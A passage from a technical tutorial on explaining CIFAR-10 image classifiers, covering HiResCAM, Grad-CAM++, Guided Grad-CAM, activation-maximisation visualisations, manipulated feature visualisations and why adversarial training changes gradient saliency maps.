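The brightest cell is at the bottom right, where the first map has a gradient of zero and the second has no activation. If these gradients are the weights of a single dense layer without a bias, the score is −2. Setting the bottom-right activation to zero leaves the score at −2, while setting the top-left one to zero lowers it to −4. Averaging the gradients has therefore made a cell with no effect on the score brighter than the one that raised it.

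HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed to correct this, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the maps:

$$\max\left(0,\;G^1\odot A^1 + G^2\odot A^2\right)=\max\left(0,\begin{pmatrix}2&-3\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\right)=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This is gradient×input with feature maps in place of pixels. Before the ReLU, the four cells add up to the score of −2.

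When a dense layer takes the grid as one long list of numbers, each cell has its own weight, so gradients vary within a map. If the network has only one such layer after its last convolution, Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights exactly the cells that increase the score. With two or more dense layers, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has this guarantee. It therefore doesn't cover the CIFAR-10 networks that Kim and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues used to test modified backward rules, which have two dense layers. If the network instead averages each map and applies a linear layer, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM agree.

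The experimental comparison adds little to the proof. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, Draelos and Carin measured each map's distance from the locations the network used. They took those locations from HiResCAM's formula, so HiResCAM's distance was zero by construction. Grad-CAM overlapped the objects slightly better than HiResCAM, with 31.8% against 29.1% on their ResNet variant, and for most classes crowd workers judged Grad-CAM's highlights larger, rounder and more focused on the object. Draelos and Carin stress that neither result measures faithfulness.

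*Rethinking Gradient Weight's Influence over Saliency Map Estimation* (Fahim, Saqib and colleagues, 2022) combines the two methods. It multiplies every feature map by the HiResCAM grid and then applies Grad-CAM's weights. Since the grid is the same for every feature map, the result is the HiResCAM map times the Grad-CAM map, or (1, 0; 0, 0) in the example. The paper's tables compare methods on ResNet-50, which ends in averaging, so at the last layer the two factors are identical and the combined map is the square of the Grad-CAM map. The improvements reported for this network would then come from the squaring or from how the method smooths and enlarges the map, not from recovering local gradients.

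### What a cell covers on a 32×32 image

Stretching All-CNN-C's 6×6 grid over the photograph makes each cell about 5.3 pixels wide. The part of the photograph that influences a cell, its receptive field, is much larger:

| Layer of All-CNN-C | Grid | Pixels between cell centres | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32×32 | 1 | 5×5 |
| 3 | 16×16 | 2 | 7×7 |
| 5 | 16×16 | 2 | 15×15 |
| 6 | 8×8 | 4 | 19×19 |
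| 8 and 9 | 6×6 | 4 | 27×27 |

The receptive fields of neighbouring cells in the last row share 23 of their 27 columns. All 36 cells have the same 7×7-pixel block near the middle of the photograph in their receptive fields, and even a corner cell depends on at least 18×18 pixels. A cell over the ship's bow may therefore be bright because of the stern or the sea. HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't remove this uncertainty, because it applies to the cells of the grid, not the pixels underneath.

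Stretching also misplaces the cells. With the padding assumed earlier for All-CNN-C, the cell centres lie at pixels 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, counting from 0. Ordinary enlargement places them at about 2, 8, 13, 18, 24 and 29, so the last column appears almost five pixels too far to the right. Drawing each cell as a 4×4 block at its true position avoids the error and leaves an empty border around the map.

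Other networks have coarser grids. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) gives 14×14 and 7×7 as typical last-layer grids for 224×224-pixel images, so these networks shrink the image by a factor of 16 or 32. They would reduce a CIFAR-10 photograph to a 2×2 grid or a single cell. Grad-CAM on a single cell colours the whole photograph evenly, whatever the network has learned. ResNets designed for CIFAR-10 shrink the image less, but a factor of 8 still leaves only a 4×4 grid.

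Zhou and colleagues found that CAM located ImageNet objects better with a finer grid. With five guesses per image, its localisation error was 49.3% on the original GoogLeNet, which has a 7×7 grid, and 43.0% on a version modified to have a 14×14 grid. Boxes from the plain gradient of the original network had an error of 50.6%, so CAM was hardly better with the coarse grid. The modified network also had a new convolutional layer, so resolution may not explain the whole improvement.

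Most software enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between cell centres with weighted averages of the nearest cells. In the 2×2 example, the point where the four Grad-CAM cells meet gets 0.375, which is not the value of any of the four. The peak of the enlarged map always falls next to a cell centre, so on a 6×6 grid it has only 36 possible positions, even when it appears to mark a ship's funnel precisely.

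*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) criticises bilinear interpolation for ignoring how cells relate to pixels. It instead computes each pixel from all the cells, with Gaussian weights based on their receptive fields. All-CNN-C's receptive fields are 27×27 pixels, so this method would make its maps much blurrier, which is appropriate given how much the fields overlap.

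*FeatUp* (2024) trains a separate model to enlarge the feature maps, from 14×14 to 224×224 in its ImageNet tests. The larger maps can separate small objects that the original grid merges. The extra detail depends partly on the separate model, so it isn't direct evidence of what the classifier used.

### Using an earlier layer

Earlier layers have finer grids and smaller receptive fields, but their features are less specific to any one class. An edge detector in layer 2 of All-CNN-C responds to a hull, a wing and a lorry alike. Selvaraju and colleagues compared layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet on an ImageNet photograph of a cat and found that localisation became progressively worse towards the input. In a 200-layer ResNet, Grad-CAM located the cat and the dog in a photograph at the last set of blocks but failed at earlier sets with finer grids.

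Averaging the gradient makes this loss worse. Suppose a feature map responds to horizontal edges, and its gradient for "ship" is 1 on the deck and −1 on an equal number of cells in the clouds. The average is zero, so Grad-CAM discards the map. HiResCAM keeps the deck as evidence for the class and the clouds as evidence against it. But HiResCAM has no guarantee at such a layer, and at earlier layers it increasingly resembles gradient×input on the pixels, including the speckle.

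Domeniconi and colleagues instead combine layers. Their method, RefineCAM, multiplies a detailed map from an early layer by coarser maps from later layers, which keeps detail only in regions that the later maps also highlight. It consistently beat existing methods on their own measure. But multiplication cannot restore anything missing from the coarser maps, which on CIFAR-10 can easily miss a mast or a bird's leg.

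The code below computes Grad-CAM and HiResCAM at any layer of a CIFAR-10 network:

```
net.eval()
A = feature maps of the chosen layer for x   # K × h × w
S = remaining layers applied to A            # ten class scores
G = gradient of S[c] w.r.t. A                # K × h × w
w = mean of G over h and w                   # K weights
raw = sum over k of w[k] * A[k]              # h × w, signed
gradcam  = max(0, raw)
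hirescam = max(0, sum over k of G[k] * A[k])
print raw; show both maps as blocks
```

Running Grad-CAM on the same image for both "ship" and "truck" helps in choosing a layer. If the two maps look alike at an early layer but differ at the last one, the early layer has a finer grid but too little class information.

### Grad-CAM++

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, set out to fix two faults: Grad-CAM often covers only part of an object, and it can miss some of several objects of the same class. They illustrate the problem with three feature maps that respond in 15, 4 and 2 of 80 cells, each with a gradient of 1 in those cells. Grad-CAM weights the maps by 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller regions almost disappear. Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients and gives each remaining one a coefficient:

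$$w_k^c=\sum_{i,j} a^{k}_{ij}\,\max(0,\,g^k_{ij}), \qquad a^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{2+g^k_{ij}\sum_{u,v}A^k_{uv}}$$

Here *g* is the gradient of the class score at a cell. For the three maps this gives weights of 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5, which are much closer together.

Gradients in real networks are usually far smaller than 1. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found that the second term in the denominator is then negligible and the coefficients stay close to 1/2. For one photograph in VGG-16, most were between 0.48 and 0.53, and the results for 10,000 more photographs were similar. With a constant coefficient, the three weights return to the ratio 15 : 4 : 2, and Grad-CAM++ loses the correction that motivated it. Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the derivation, and coefficients with magnitudes above a million where the denominator was close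 to zero.

In most cases, Grad-CAM++ reduces to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed before averaging. In the 2×2 example, it gives (0.25, 0; 0, 0.5), so its brightest cell is still the one with no effect on the score. Removing negative gradients also discards the features that count against a class, which could make the maps for automobile and truck harder to tell apart. Fahim and colleagues show photographs of a seabird whose Grad-CAM++ maps for two species look similar.

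Experiments don't settle whether Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++ is better. A common test multiplies the photograph by the map and measures how far the network's confidence falls, where a smaller fall is better. On ImageNet photographs, Fahim and colleagues measured a drop of 67% for Grad-CAM++ and 79% for Grad-CAM. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of a compact network for plant diseases, found the reverse, with drops of 61.6% for Grad-CAM++ and 41.5% for Grad-CAM. The test also rewards large highlights, and Domeniconi and colleagues point out that an entirely white map gets a perfect score. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, concludes that no weighting rule yet guarantees faithfulness while also giving high resolution and requiring little computation.

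None of these comparisons used CIFAR-10. On a CIFAR-10 network that ends in averaging, the choice between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ at the last layer depends on whether features with negative weights should count. They should count when the aim is to explain why the network chose one class over another.

More accurate networks don't necessarily produce more faithful maps. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) computed last-layer Grad-CAM maps at ten stages of training for each of three architectures on subsets of ImageNet. As accuracy rose from about 10% to 80%, their measure of Grad-CAM's faithfulness showed no consistent trend. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the maps became more sensitive to small changes in the image.

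### Guided Grad-CAM

Guided Grad-CAM is meant to recover fine detail while still using the last layer. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the Grad-CAM map and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map of the same photograph. For a tiger cat, the product showed the animal's stripes, which the coarse map could not show.

In Guided Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM selects the region and guided backpropagation supplies the detail inside it, largely by copying the photograph's edges. Sharp stripes in the combined map therefore show that the selected region contains stripes, not that the network relied on them. Draelos and Carin cite earlier tests in which Guided Grad-CAM still looked convincing after the network's weights had been randomised, although Grad-CAM alone passed. On CIFAR-10, the choice of class affects the picture mainly through a mask of 36 cells or fewer, so the maps for two classes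 can look almost the same when their masks overlap.

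## Images made by gradient ascent

A saliency map explains the score of one photograph. To see what raises the ship score in general, one can use the gradient to build an image step by step, without a photograph.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, called this activation maximisation. They searched for the image of a given size that most excites one unit:

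$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert=\rho}\; h(x)$$

Here *h* is the unit's value before its nonlinearity and *ρ* is the average norm of the training images. They started from random noise, took a step along the gradient, rescaled the image to norm *ρ*, and repeated until the activation almost stopped growing. Their networks were trained on MNIST digits and 12×12 patches of natural scenes, and were not convolutional. To their surprise, most of the nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern.

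Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to the class scores of their ImageNet network, with a penalty in place of the fixed norm:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; S_c(x) - \lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$$

Each step then shrinks the image slightly and adds a multiple of the gradient:

$$x \leftarrow (1-2\eta\lambda)\,x + \eta\,\nabla S_c(x)$$

where *η* is the step size. They began with an all-zero image and added the average training image to the result for display. Maximising the probability instead of the class score gave less distinct pictures.

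Without a limit on the size of the pixel values, the score may have no maximum. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every pixel value doubles the score. In the two-pixel network from earlier sections, ascent from (1, 0.5) follows the gradient (6, −3) forever. With a size penalty of *λ* = 0.5 it stops at (6, −3), and with *λ* = 1 it stops at (3, −1.5), which is the same pattern at half the contrast.

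### A class or a filter of a CIFAR-10 network

```
net.eval()                          # the weights stay fixed
x = 0.1 * random noise              # 3 × 32 × 32; 0 = average colour
for t in 1 .. steps:
    J = net(x)[c] - lam * sum(x * x)
    x = x + eta * (gradient of J w.r.t. x)
show x * std + mean, cut off at 0 and 1
compare net(x)[c] with the scores of real photographs of class c
```

The last line shows how far the ascent has gone. If real ships score between 5 and 15 and the synthetic image scores 80, the network is far outside the range that photographs produce. For All-CNN-C, maximising the average of the values before the last ReLU works better, because that ReLU can block the gradient entirely.

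Gradient ascent can also visualise a filter by maximising a value from the filter's feature map, again taken before the ReLU, instead of the class score. Two common choices are the value of a single cell and the average over the whole map. A single cell depends only on the pixels in its receptive field, so the pattern stays within that patch. The average weights every position equally, so the pattern tends to repeat across the picture. This repetition comes from the averaging and doesn't indicate how often the pattern occurs in photographs. All-CNN-C's class scores are also averages, so a ship image from this network may well contain pieces of ship in several places.

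Gradient ascent is unnecessary for a first-layer filter, because the 3×3 patch of a given norm that excites the filter most is a scaled copy of the filter's own 27 weights.

### Why the result is usually noise

Suppose the gradient of the ship score has an average absolute value of 0.1 over the 3,072 colour values. Moving every value by 0.02 (about five of the 255 brightness levels) in the direction that raises the score increases it by roughly 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 6.1, as long as few ReLUs switch on or off. If a rival class's score does not change, the odds of "ship" against it grow more than 400-fold. Each change is nearly invisible, and together they look like speckle. Gradient ascent follows the direction that raises the score fastest, so it tends to produce this speckle instead of a hull, which would take large, coordinated changes to hundreds of pixels.

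Training does little to prevent this, because it constrains the scores only on photographs, which contain little fine alternating detail. The architecture also contributes. In a 3×3 convolution with a stride of two, an input pixel falls under one, two or four placements of the filter, depending on whether its row and column are odd or even. The backward pass adds up one term for each placement, which can imprint a fine grid on the gradient.

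*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports unrecognisable images that networks classified with 99.99% confidence. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares the artefacts of unrestrained gradient ascent to those in adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction. High confidence in a synthetic image therefore does not mean that the image shows the class.

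### Penalties, blurring, shifts and frequencies

Every remedy restricts or steers the search, and so adds something that did not come from the network. The size penalty adds a preference for average colour. It does little against noise, because it ignores how the pixel values are arranged:

| Row of four pixels | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute differences between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 4 | 6 |
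| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 4 | 2 |

**Smoothness penalties.** The last column is a one-dimensional total variation, and penalising it favours the smoother row. For an image, the penalty is

$$\sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}$$

With *β* = 1, the penalty for a jump of 2 equals the penalty for two successive jumps of 1, so sharp edges between flat patches remain. With *β* = 2, the single jump is penalised twice as much as the two smaller ones, and edges soften. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), which reconstructs photographs from a network's activations, sets *β* above 1 to avoid artefacts, although this loses some sharpness. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) extends the approach to activation maximisation. Because the penalty creates the flat patches, a uniform grey shape in a ship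 image may look like a hull when the penalty has merged a few scattered grey pixels.

An appendix to *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* describes a Gaussian blur of radius 0.3 pixels after every step. If the radius is the standard deviation, 100 such blurs reduce a one-pixel checkerboard to about 5% of its contrast but leave stripes with a period of eight pixels at about 80%. Fine detail survives only where the gradient keeps restoring it. Halving the step size while keeping the blur makes the picture smoother, because each step then restores less of the detail that the blur removes. A blurry class image is therefore not evidence that the network ignores fine detail. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combines several regularisers of this kind to get clearer pictures.

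**Random shifts** move the image by a few pixels before each gradient computation, often with a small rotation or change of scale. The ascent then favours patterns that raise the score in many positions. Shifting a single-pixel checkerboard by one pixel turns it into its negative, so any increase in score at one position is lost at the next. The method assumes that exact position doesn't matter. If a network relies on a watermark in one corner, that assumption is false, and the shifts could weaken the watermark in the picture.

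*Feature Visualization* (2017), whose method became standard, works in frequency space, optimising the strengths of the waves that make up the image instead of its pixels. Dividing each strength by the wave's frequency *f* makes every step in that wave smaller by a factor of *f*². A wave with sixteen cycles across the image then grows 256 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle under an equal gradient. Every image remains reachable, so a long enough ascent can still bring back high-frequency noise. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) constrains the image further with a method called MACO. It fixes the strength of every wave at a value typical of natural images and optimises only the phases, which determine where the waves line up. About half of the numbers that describe the image then come from photographs.

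Some of these remedies are less effective on CIFAR-10 because its images are small. The finest wave in a 32×32 image has 16 cycles, compared with 112 in a 224×224 image, so frequency scaling separates coarse detail from fine much less. Blurring that removes speckle also removes masts, legs and eyes, which are often one or two pixels wide. A 16-pixel shift in a 224-pixel image corresponds to about two pixels here, and a five-degree rotation moves even the corner pixels by less than two. The size penalty works as it does on large images, but it does the least to reduce noise. A weak smoothness penalty with shifts of one or two pixels seems the most sensible start, and comparing several penalty strengths shows which shapes depend on the penalty.

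Recent work such as *SALVE* (2025) still combines a size penalty, total variation and random transformations. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that hand-designed regularisers may introduce external biases. Generative models trained on photographs make the images far more realistic, but *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) points out that it is then unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the generator.

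### An adversarially trained classifier

Another option is to change the classifier through adversarial training, which trains a network on images perturbed to raise its loss. This makes the network's gradients follow recognisable features of objects. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) found that gradient ascent on such a network gives realistic images without a smoothness penalty, blurring or frequency scaling.

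The CIFAR-10 classifier was a ResNet-50 trained against perturbations with a norm of up to 0.5. Each generated ship started as a random image drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of real ship images. Sixty gradient steps of size 0.5 then changed the image to lower the loss for "ship". The image could move a distance of up to 30 from its start, 60 times the largest perturbation in training. A network trained with a bound of 1.0 gave almost the same results.

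They measured quality with the Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier assigns the images confidently to varied classes:

| Source of images | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| training photographs | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN, a generative model | 9.22 | 233.1 |
| WGAN-GP, an earlier generative model | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

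The CIFAR-10 result is respectable for a network that was not trained to generate images, although both dedicated models did better. The higher ImageNet score overstates the quality of the images because, as Santurkar and colleagues note, they are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too, including the one that computes the score. BigGAN scored 7.4 and their method scored 36.0 on a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better.

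The images have two limitations as visualisations. First, the starting distribution already supplies the typical colours and rough layout of a ship photograph. Also starting from plain noise, and displaying the starting images, would help show what the classifier contributes. Second, the images apply to the robust network, not to an ordinary one with the same architecture. They can still reveal what the robust network learned. For example, when Santurkar and colleagues used one robust classifier to turn zebras into horses, the translation failed, apparently because the network associated "horse" with blue sky.

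Follow-up work has mostly focused on image generation. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a network trained against smaller perturbations, which keeps the network's accuracy high. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses a robust classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image step by step.

### Do the images help people predict a unit's response?

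If a synthetic image shows what a unit detects, people who see it should be able to predict which photographs will activate the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on feature maps throughout a network trained on ImageNet. Participants saw reference images for a feature map, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization* or photographs that produced extreme activations in the feature map.

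| References shown | Participants | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| main comparison | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| one strongly activating image | 23 | 64% | 73% |
| nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 23 | 72% | 91% |

Participants without references scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The synthetic images were therefore informative, but the photographs were more so, and people answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. Experts did no better than lay participants, and participants did not do significantly better on feature maps chosen for their clear pictures than on randomly chosen ones.

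One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural images. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether synthetic images better distinguish what activates a unit, such as a bird's beak, from what merely appears with it, such as the surrounding grass. Zimmermann (2021) tested this more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by asking people how covering part of a photograph would change a unit's activation. They were right 68% of the time with synthetic images and 60% with none, and simpler visualisations did about as well. Larger networks don't seem to help either. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compares nine networks and finds no gain in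 interpretability from more parameters or more training data.

Photographs also show the variety of inputs that activate a unit. *Feature Visualization* cautions that an optimised image may show only one facet of what a unit responds to. Searching a large dataset for strongly activating photographs can take a long time, but a small network can process all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in seconds, so there is little reason to show a synthetic image without the nine photographs that activate the unit most.

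### Pictures detached from normal behaviour

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to its response to photographs. They added a small circuit to an ImageNet network, with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from images produced during gradient ascent. For a photograph, the circuit passes on the original unit's activation, say for feathers. For a synthetic image, it passes on another unit's activation, say for doughnuts. A visualisation of the output then shows a doughnut, although among photographs the unit responds only to feathers. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time, because images from gradient ascent begin as noise and are easy to tell from photographs. Manipulating every visualisation in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

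Their second method relies on synthetic images producing much higher activations than photographs. They added terms that are zero for every photograph and take effect only when activations exceed the range photographs produce. The pictures for all 512 units in one layer were then nearly identical, and accuracy did not change. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, later manipulated such pictures by retraining only the weights, including in CIFAR-10 networks.

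Most networks have no hidden circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified network. For each layer, they measured how similarly a class's synthetic image and its photographs activated the units. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The value was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. It rose in later layers, as expected, because the ascent maximises a unit in the last layer. A synthetic cat image thus reached a high cat score largely through different activations than a photograph of a cat does. The test covered one network and one visualisation method, but it takes little compute to repeat on CIFAR-10.

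They also proved that the images with the highest and lowest activation, and the values there, generally don't determine how a unit responds to anything else. Two units with a single input *x* between 0 and 1 show why:

$$u(x)=\max(0,\,10x-9), \qquad v(x)=\min(1,\,10x)$$

The functions *u* and *v* both reach their minimum of 0 at *x* = 0 and their maximum of 1 at *x* = 1, so they could have the same pictures, even though *u* is 0 and *v* is 1 at *x* = 0.5. The theorem rules out a guarantee that such images predict responses to other inputs, but this is consistent with Borowski's participants doing well on average. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using the images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside photographs from the dataset.

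VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, adjusts the image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those for a set of reference photographs, instead of maximising an activation. On ImageNet networks, this gives more recognisable pictures with less repetition. But Geirhos and colleagues test for similarity to natural activations, which is close to what VITAL optimises, so a good result on their test would be weaker evidence for VITAL's images than for images made by maximising an activation. For a class image, the references are photographs of that class, so some of what makes a ship image look like a ship may come from the photographs.

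## Why gradient maps are noisy, and what adversarial training changes

In the plain gradient map of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, bright pixels are usually scattered across the background, while much of the object stays dark. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but they disagree about whether the scattered pixels mean anything. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether this noise reflects learned features or the limitations of the method.

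### Rival explanations

Kim and colleagues list three earlier explanations and add the last one in this table:

| Explanation | What it says about the speckle | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses scattered pixels | It is real information | Change those pixels and see whether the prediction changes |
| The gradient jumps between linear regions | It is local variation that differs in nearly identical images | Average the gradient over such images and see whether the speckle fades |
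| The score is saturated | Important pixels are dark because the score has levelled off | Average the gradient along a path from a baseline and see whether the object appears |
| Irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs | It comes from features the network failed to filter out | Block those features inside the network and see whether the score holds |

More than one of these explanations could be true. Kim and colleagues object that people had built attribution methods on the second and third without rigorously testing those explanations. SmoothGrad does reduce speckle, as the second explanation predicts, but Smilkov and colleagues left open why it works. Saturation explains why a ship's hull might be dark in the map. It doesn't directly explain why the sky is bright, but it could still contribute, because rescaling a map with a dark hull makes noise in the sky look stronger.

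The first explanation is partly true by definition, because small changes to the speckled pixels can raise the score, as gradient ascent shows. The dispute is about whether the network relies on those pixels when it classifies an ordinary photograph.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) describes a dataset that a classifier can label almost perfectly using only weakly predictive features. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals the label, say, 95% of the time, and many weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of *η* times the label and a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and an *η* of 0.04, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.6% of the time, but the sign of their average matches it more than 99.99% of the time. If a classifier uses this average and ignores the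 strong feature, its gradient is the same for every weak feature and zero for the strong one, so a gradient map with no visible structure would be faithful to it.

### The corner patch and the blocked features

To test whether the speckle always marks useful pixels, Kim and colleagues replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10×10 patch of random values. The patch covered about 10% of the image and carried no information about the label. A network trained on these images reached a test accuracy of 73.1%, against 74.6% for the same architecture trained on the original images. Its gradient maps still consistently marked the patch across the test images. Kim and colleagues direct readers to the inner 8×8 pixels, because a 3×3 filter near the patch's edge also covers part of the photograph.

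They conclude that gradient maps can be untruthful. The experiment shows that a bright pixel need not contain information about the label, but it doesn't show that the network ignores that pixel. When Kim and colleagues used this set-up to compare attribution methods, they gave every image the same patch, so training never penalised the network for reacting to changes in the patch. A filter that detects the edges of ships will also respond to edges in the patch, so the bright corner may reflect a real sensitivity. Giving a test image a different random patch and measuring the change in its class scores would show whether it does.

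In the comparison, Rectified Gradient, which passes back only the gradients of the most influential units, put little attribution on the patch. DeepLIFT did about as well, while the other methods put more attribution there.

In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified photographs, ten per class. They then blocked more and more of the activations in intermediate layers, in random order, either on the object or on the background. After each step they recorded how far the correct class's score exceeded the next highest score, and they averaged the results over 50 random orders. Blocking object activations reduced this margin more than blocking background activations. Yet when they inspected the feature maps by eye, the network seemed to retain background features about as often as object features. They left a numerical comparison to future work.

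This supports the view that the network passes on many features that matter little to its decision. But an activation in this network's last convolutional layer depends on a window of 14×14 pixels, so blocking an activation just outside a ship also removes some information about the ship. The network classified all 100 photographs correctly, so the sample includes no case in which the background misled it.

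Kim and colleagues propose that the noise then accumulates. In an ImageNet network, they saw small gradients on irrelevant regions in the late layers and much larger ones near the input. They attribute this growth to repeated multiplication, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the backward pass multiplies the object's gradient just as many times. The gradient on irrelevant regions has to grow faster than the object's to reach a similar size, and they do not explain why it would. They also caution that the patch experiment does not imply that all noise corresponds to irrelevant features.

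### Adversarial training

An ordinary network learns from the training images as they are. In adversarial training, the optimiser first looks for a small change *δ* to each image that raises the loss as much as possible, and then adjusts the weights *θ* to lower the loss on the changed image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

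The limit *ε* keeps the changes small. It can apply to each colour value separately (an ℓ∞ limit) or to the Euclidean length of the whole change (an ℓ2 limit). For CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues allowed changes of 4/255 per colour value, which is four brightness levels, or a total length of 0.314. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so software approximates it with a few gradient steps:

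```
for each batch (x, y):                    # pixel values from 0 to 1
    d = random values between -eps and eps
    repeat 8 times:
        g = gradient of loss(net(x + d), y) w.r.t. d
        d = d + (eps / 4) * sign(g)
        d = d cut off at -eps and eps
        d = (x + d cut off at 0 and 1) - x
    update the weights to lower loss(net(x + d), y)
```

Adversarial training with eight inner steps takes about nine times as many forward and backward passes per update as standard training. This is practical for a small CIFAR-10 network.

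Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradients of standard and adversarially trained, or robust, networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. They used the gradient of the loss, which also contains the gradients of the competing classes, and only clipped extreme values and rescaled the result. The standard networks' gradients showed no coherent pattern, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other recognisable features of the object. Tsipras and colleagues compared the pictures by eye and call their experiments exploratory.

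They also followed the loss gradient up to an ℓ2 distance of 4.7 from a CIFAR-10 image, 15 times the limit used in training. For a standard network, the result looked like a noisy copy of the original photograph. For a robust network, it often looked like a member of another class. This makes it unlikely that adversarial training merely hides a network's sensitivity behind a clean gradient.

### Why the gradients become sparser

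For a small *ε* and an ℓ∞ limit, the inner maximum is approximately the ordinary loss plus a penalty on its gradient:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

With an ℓ2 limit, the gradient's Euclidean length replaces the sum of absolute values. The difference matters even for an image with two pixels. Suppose their values are 2 and 1, and a linear classifier needs a score of 4:

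| Weights | Score | Largest drop, ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 | Largest drop, ℓ2 limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1.6, 0.8) | 4 | 1.20 | 0.89 |

Relying on one pixel is safer than using two under the ℓ∞ limit, but less safe under the ℓ2 limit. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit should therefore favour maps with few bright pixels.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a more general result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They let the training set and the network grow while *ε* and the usual penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates. In the limit, training selects one of the most accurate classifiers by balancing a small average gradient against low complexity. If the perturbation is bounded in the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values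 of its entries. The proof covers only classification into two classes, and its training objective matches standard adversarial training only for certain loss functions.

Their experiments suggest that the effect extends to deeper networks. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several values of *ε* and five random seeds. Even a small *ε*, which hardly changed the accuracy, made the gradients smaller and sparser. One of their measures counts gradient values below a fixed threshold, so it would rise even if all the values shrank by the same factor. But Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't depend on the overall scale, also increased. Hoyer sparsity did not increase with an ℓ2 limit, which fits the two-pixel example.

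Bhusal and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal attributions and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of it. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ adversarial training raised the index from 0.49 to 0.68 for the plain gradient and from 0.61 to 0.71 for integrated gradients. The maps also changed less when noise was added to the image. Relative to changes in the class scores, however, the plain gradient maps became less stable, going from 2.33 to 2.55 on a scale where lower is better. Bhusal and colleagues treat this as a drawback of adversarial training, but it may partly reflect the measure. Adversarial training also makes the scores change less, which raises the ratio even if the maps are no more erratic. Their proposed remedy, adding a smoothing layer to the network, lowered the figure only to 2.54.

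### Why the gradients look like the object

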